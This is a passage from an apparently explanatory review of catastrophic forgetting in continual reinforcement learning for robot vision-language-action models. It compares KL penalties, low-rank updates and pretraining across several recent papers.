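Hu and colleagues attribute the result to combining a large pretrained model, low-rank updates and reinforcement learning on the model's own actions. They report that removing any one of these increased forgetting significantly. GRPO may also have helped because it needs no value function. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) supports the view that pretraining helps. It found that a large pretrained robot model needed only a small store of old data to keep its skills during further imitation learning, while small policies trained from scratch forgot much more. Skills the large model seemed to have lost came back quickly with more training.

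*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting when vision-language models, which answer questions about images but do not act, learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty did not prevent this, and it made new tasks harder to learn. The paper also found that divergence on the current task tracks forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. This is consistent with the NetHack results, where kickstarting protected the Sokoban skill poorly.

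Developers of robot models differ on whether to use the penalty. The training objective in *RLinf-VLA* (2025) has no KL term, while *PAPO-VLA* (2026) includes one toward a fixed reference policy, and *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) starts with a coefficient of 0.02. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the penalty and reports a 22% gain in average success over supervised fine-tuning when a robot model learns tasks in sequence. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of reinforcement learning. The reward also depends on how closely the model's actions match expert demonstrations, so the reward itself discourages drift.

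For a large model that can already do many of its new tasks, low-rank reinforcement learning without a KL penalty is a reasonable first choice, as long as the developer also tests skills outside the training. Hu and colleagues' models began with average success rates between 56% and 83% on the tasks they were about to learn, so they could earn rewards without changing much. They could also start each task without completing another first. A Minecraft agent has to master wood and stone before it can practise with iron, and none of these robot experiments tests whether a large model would keep its unused skills during such a delay.
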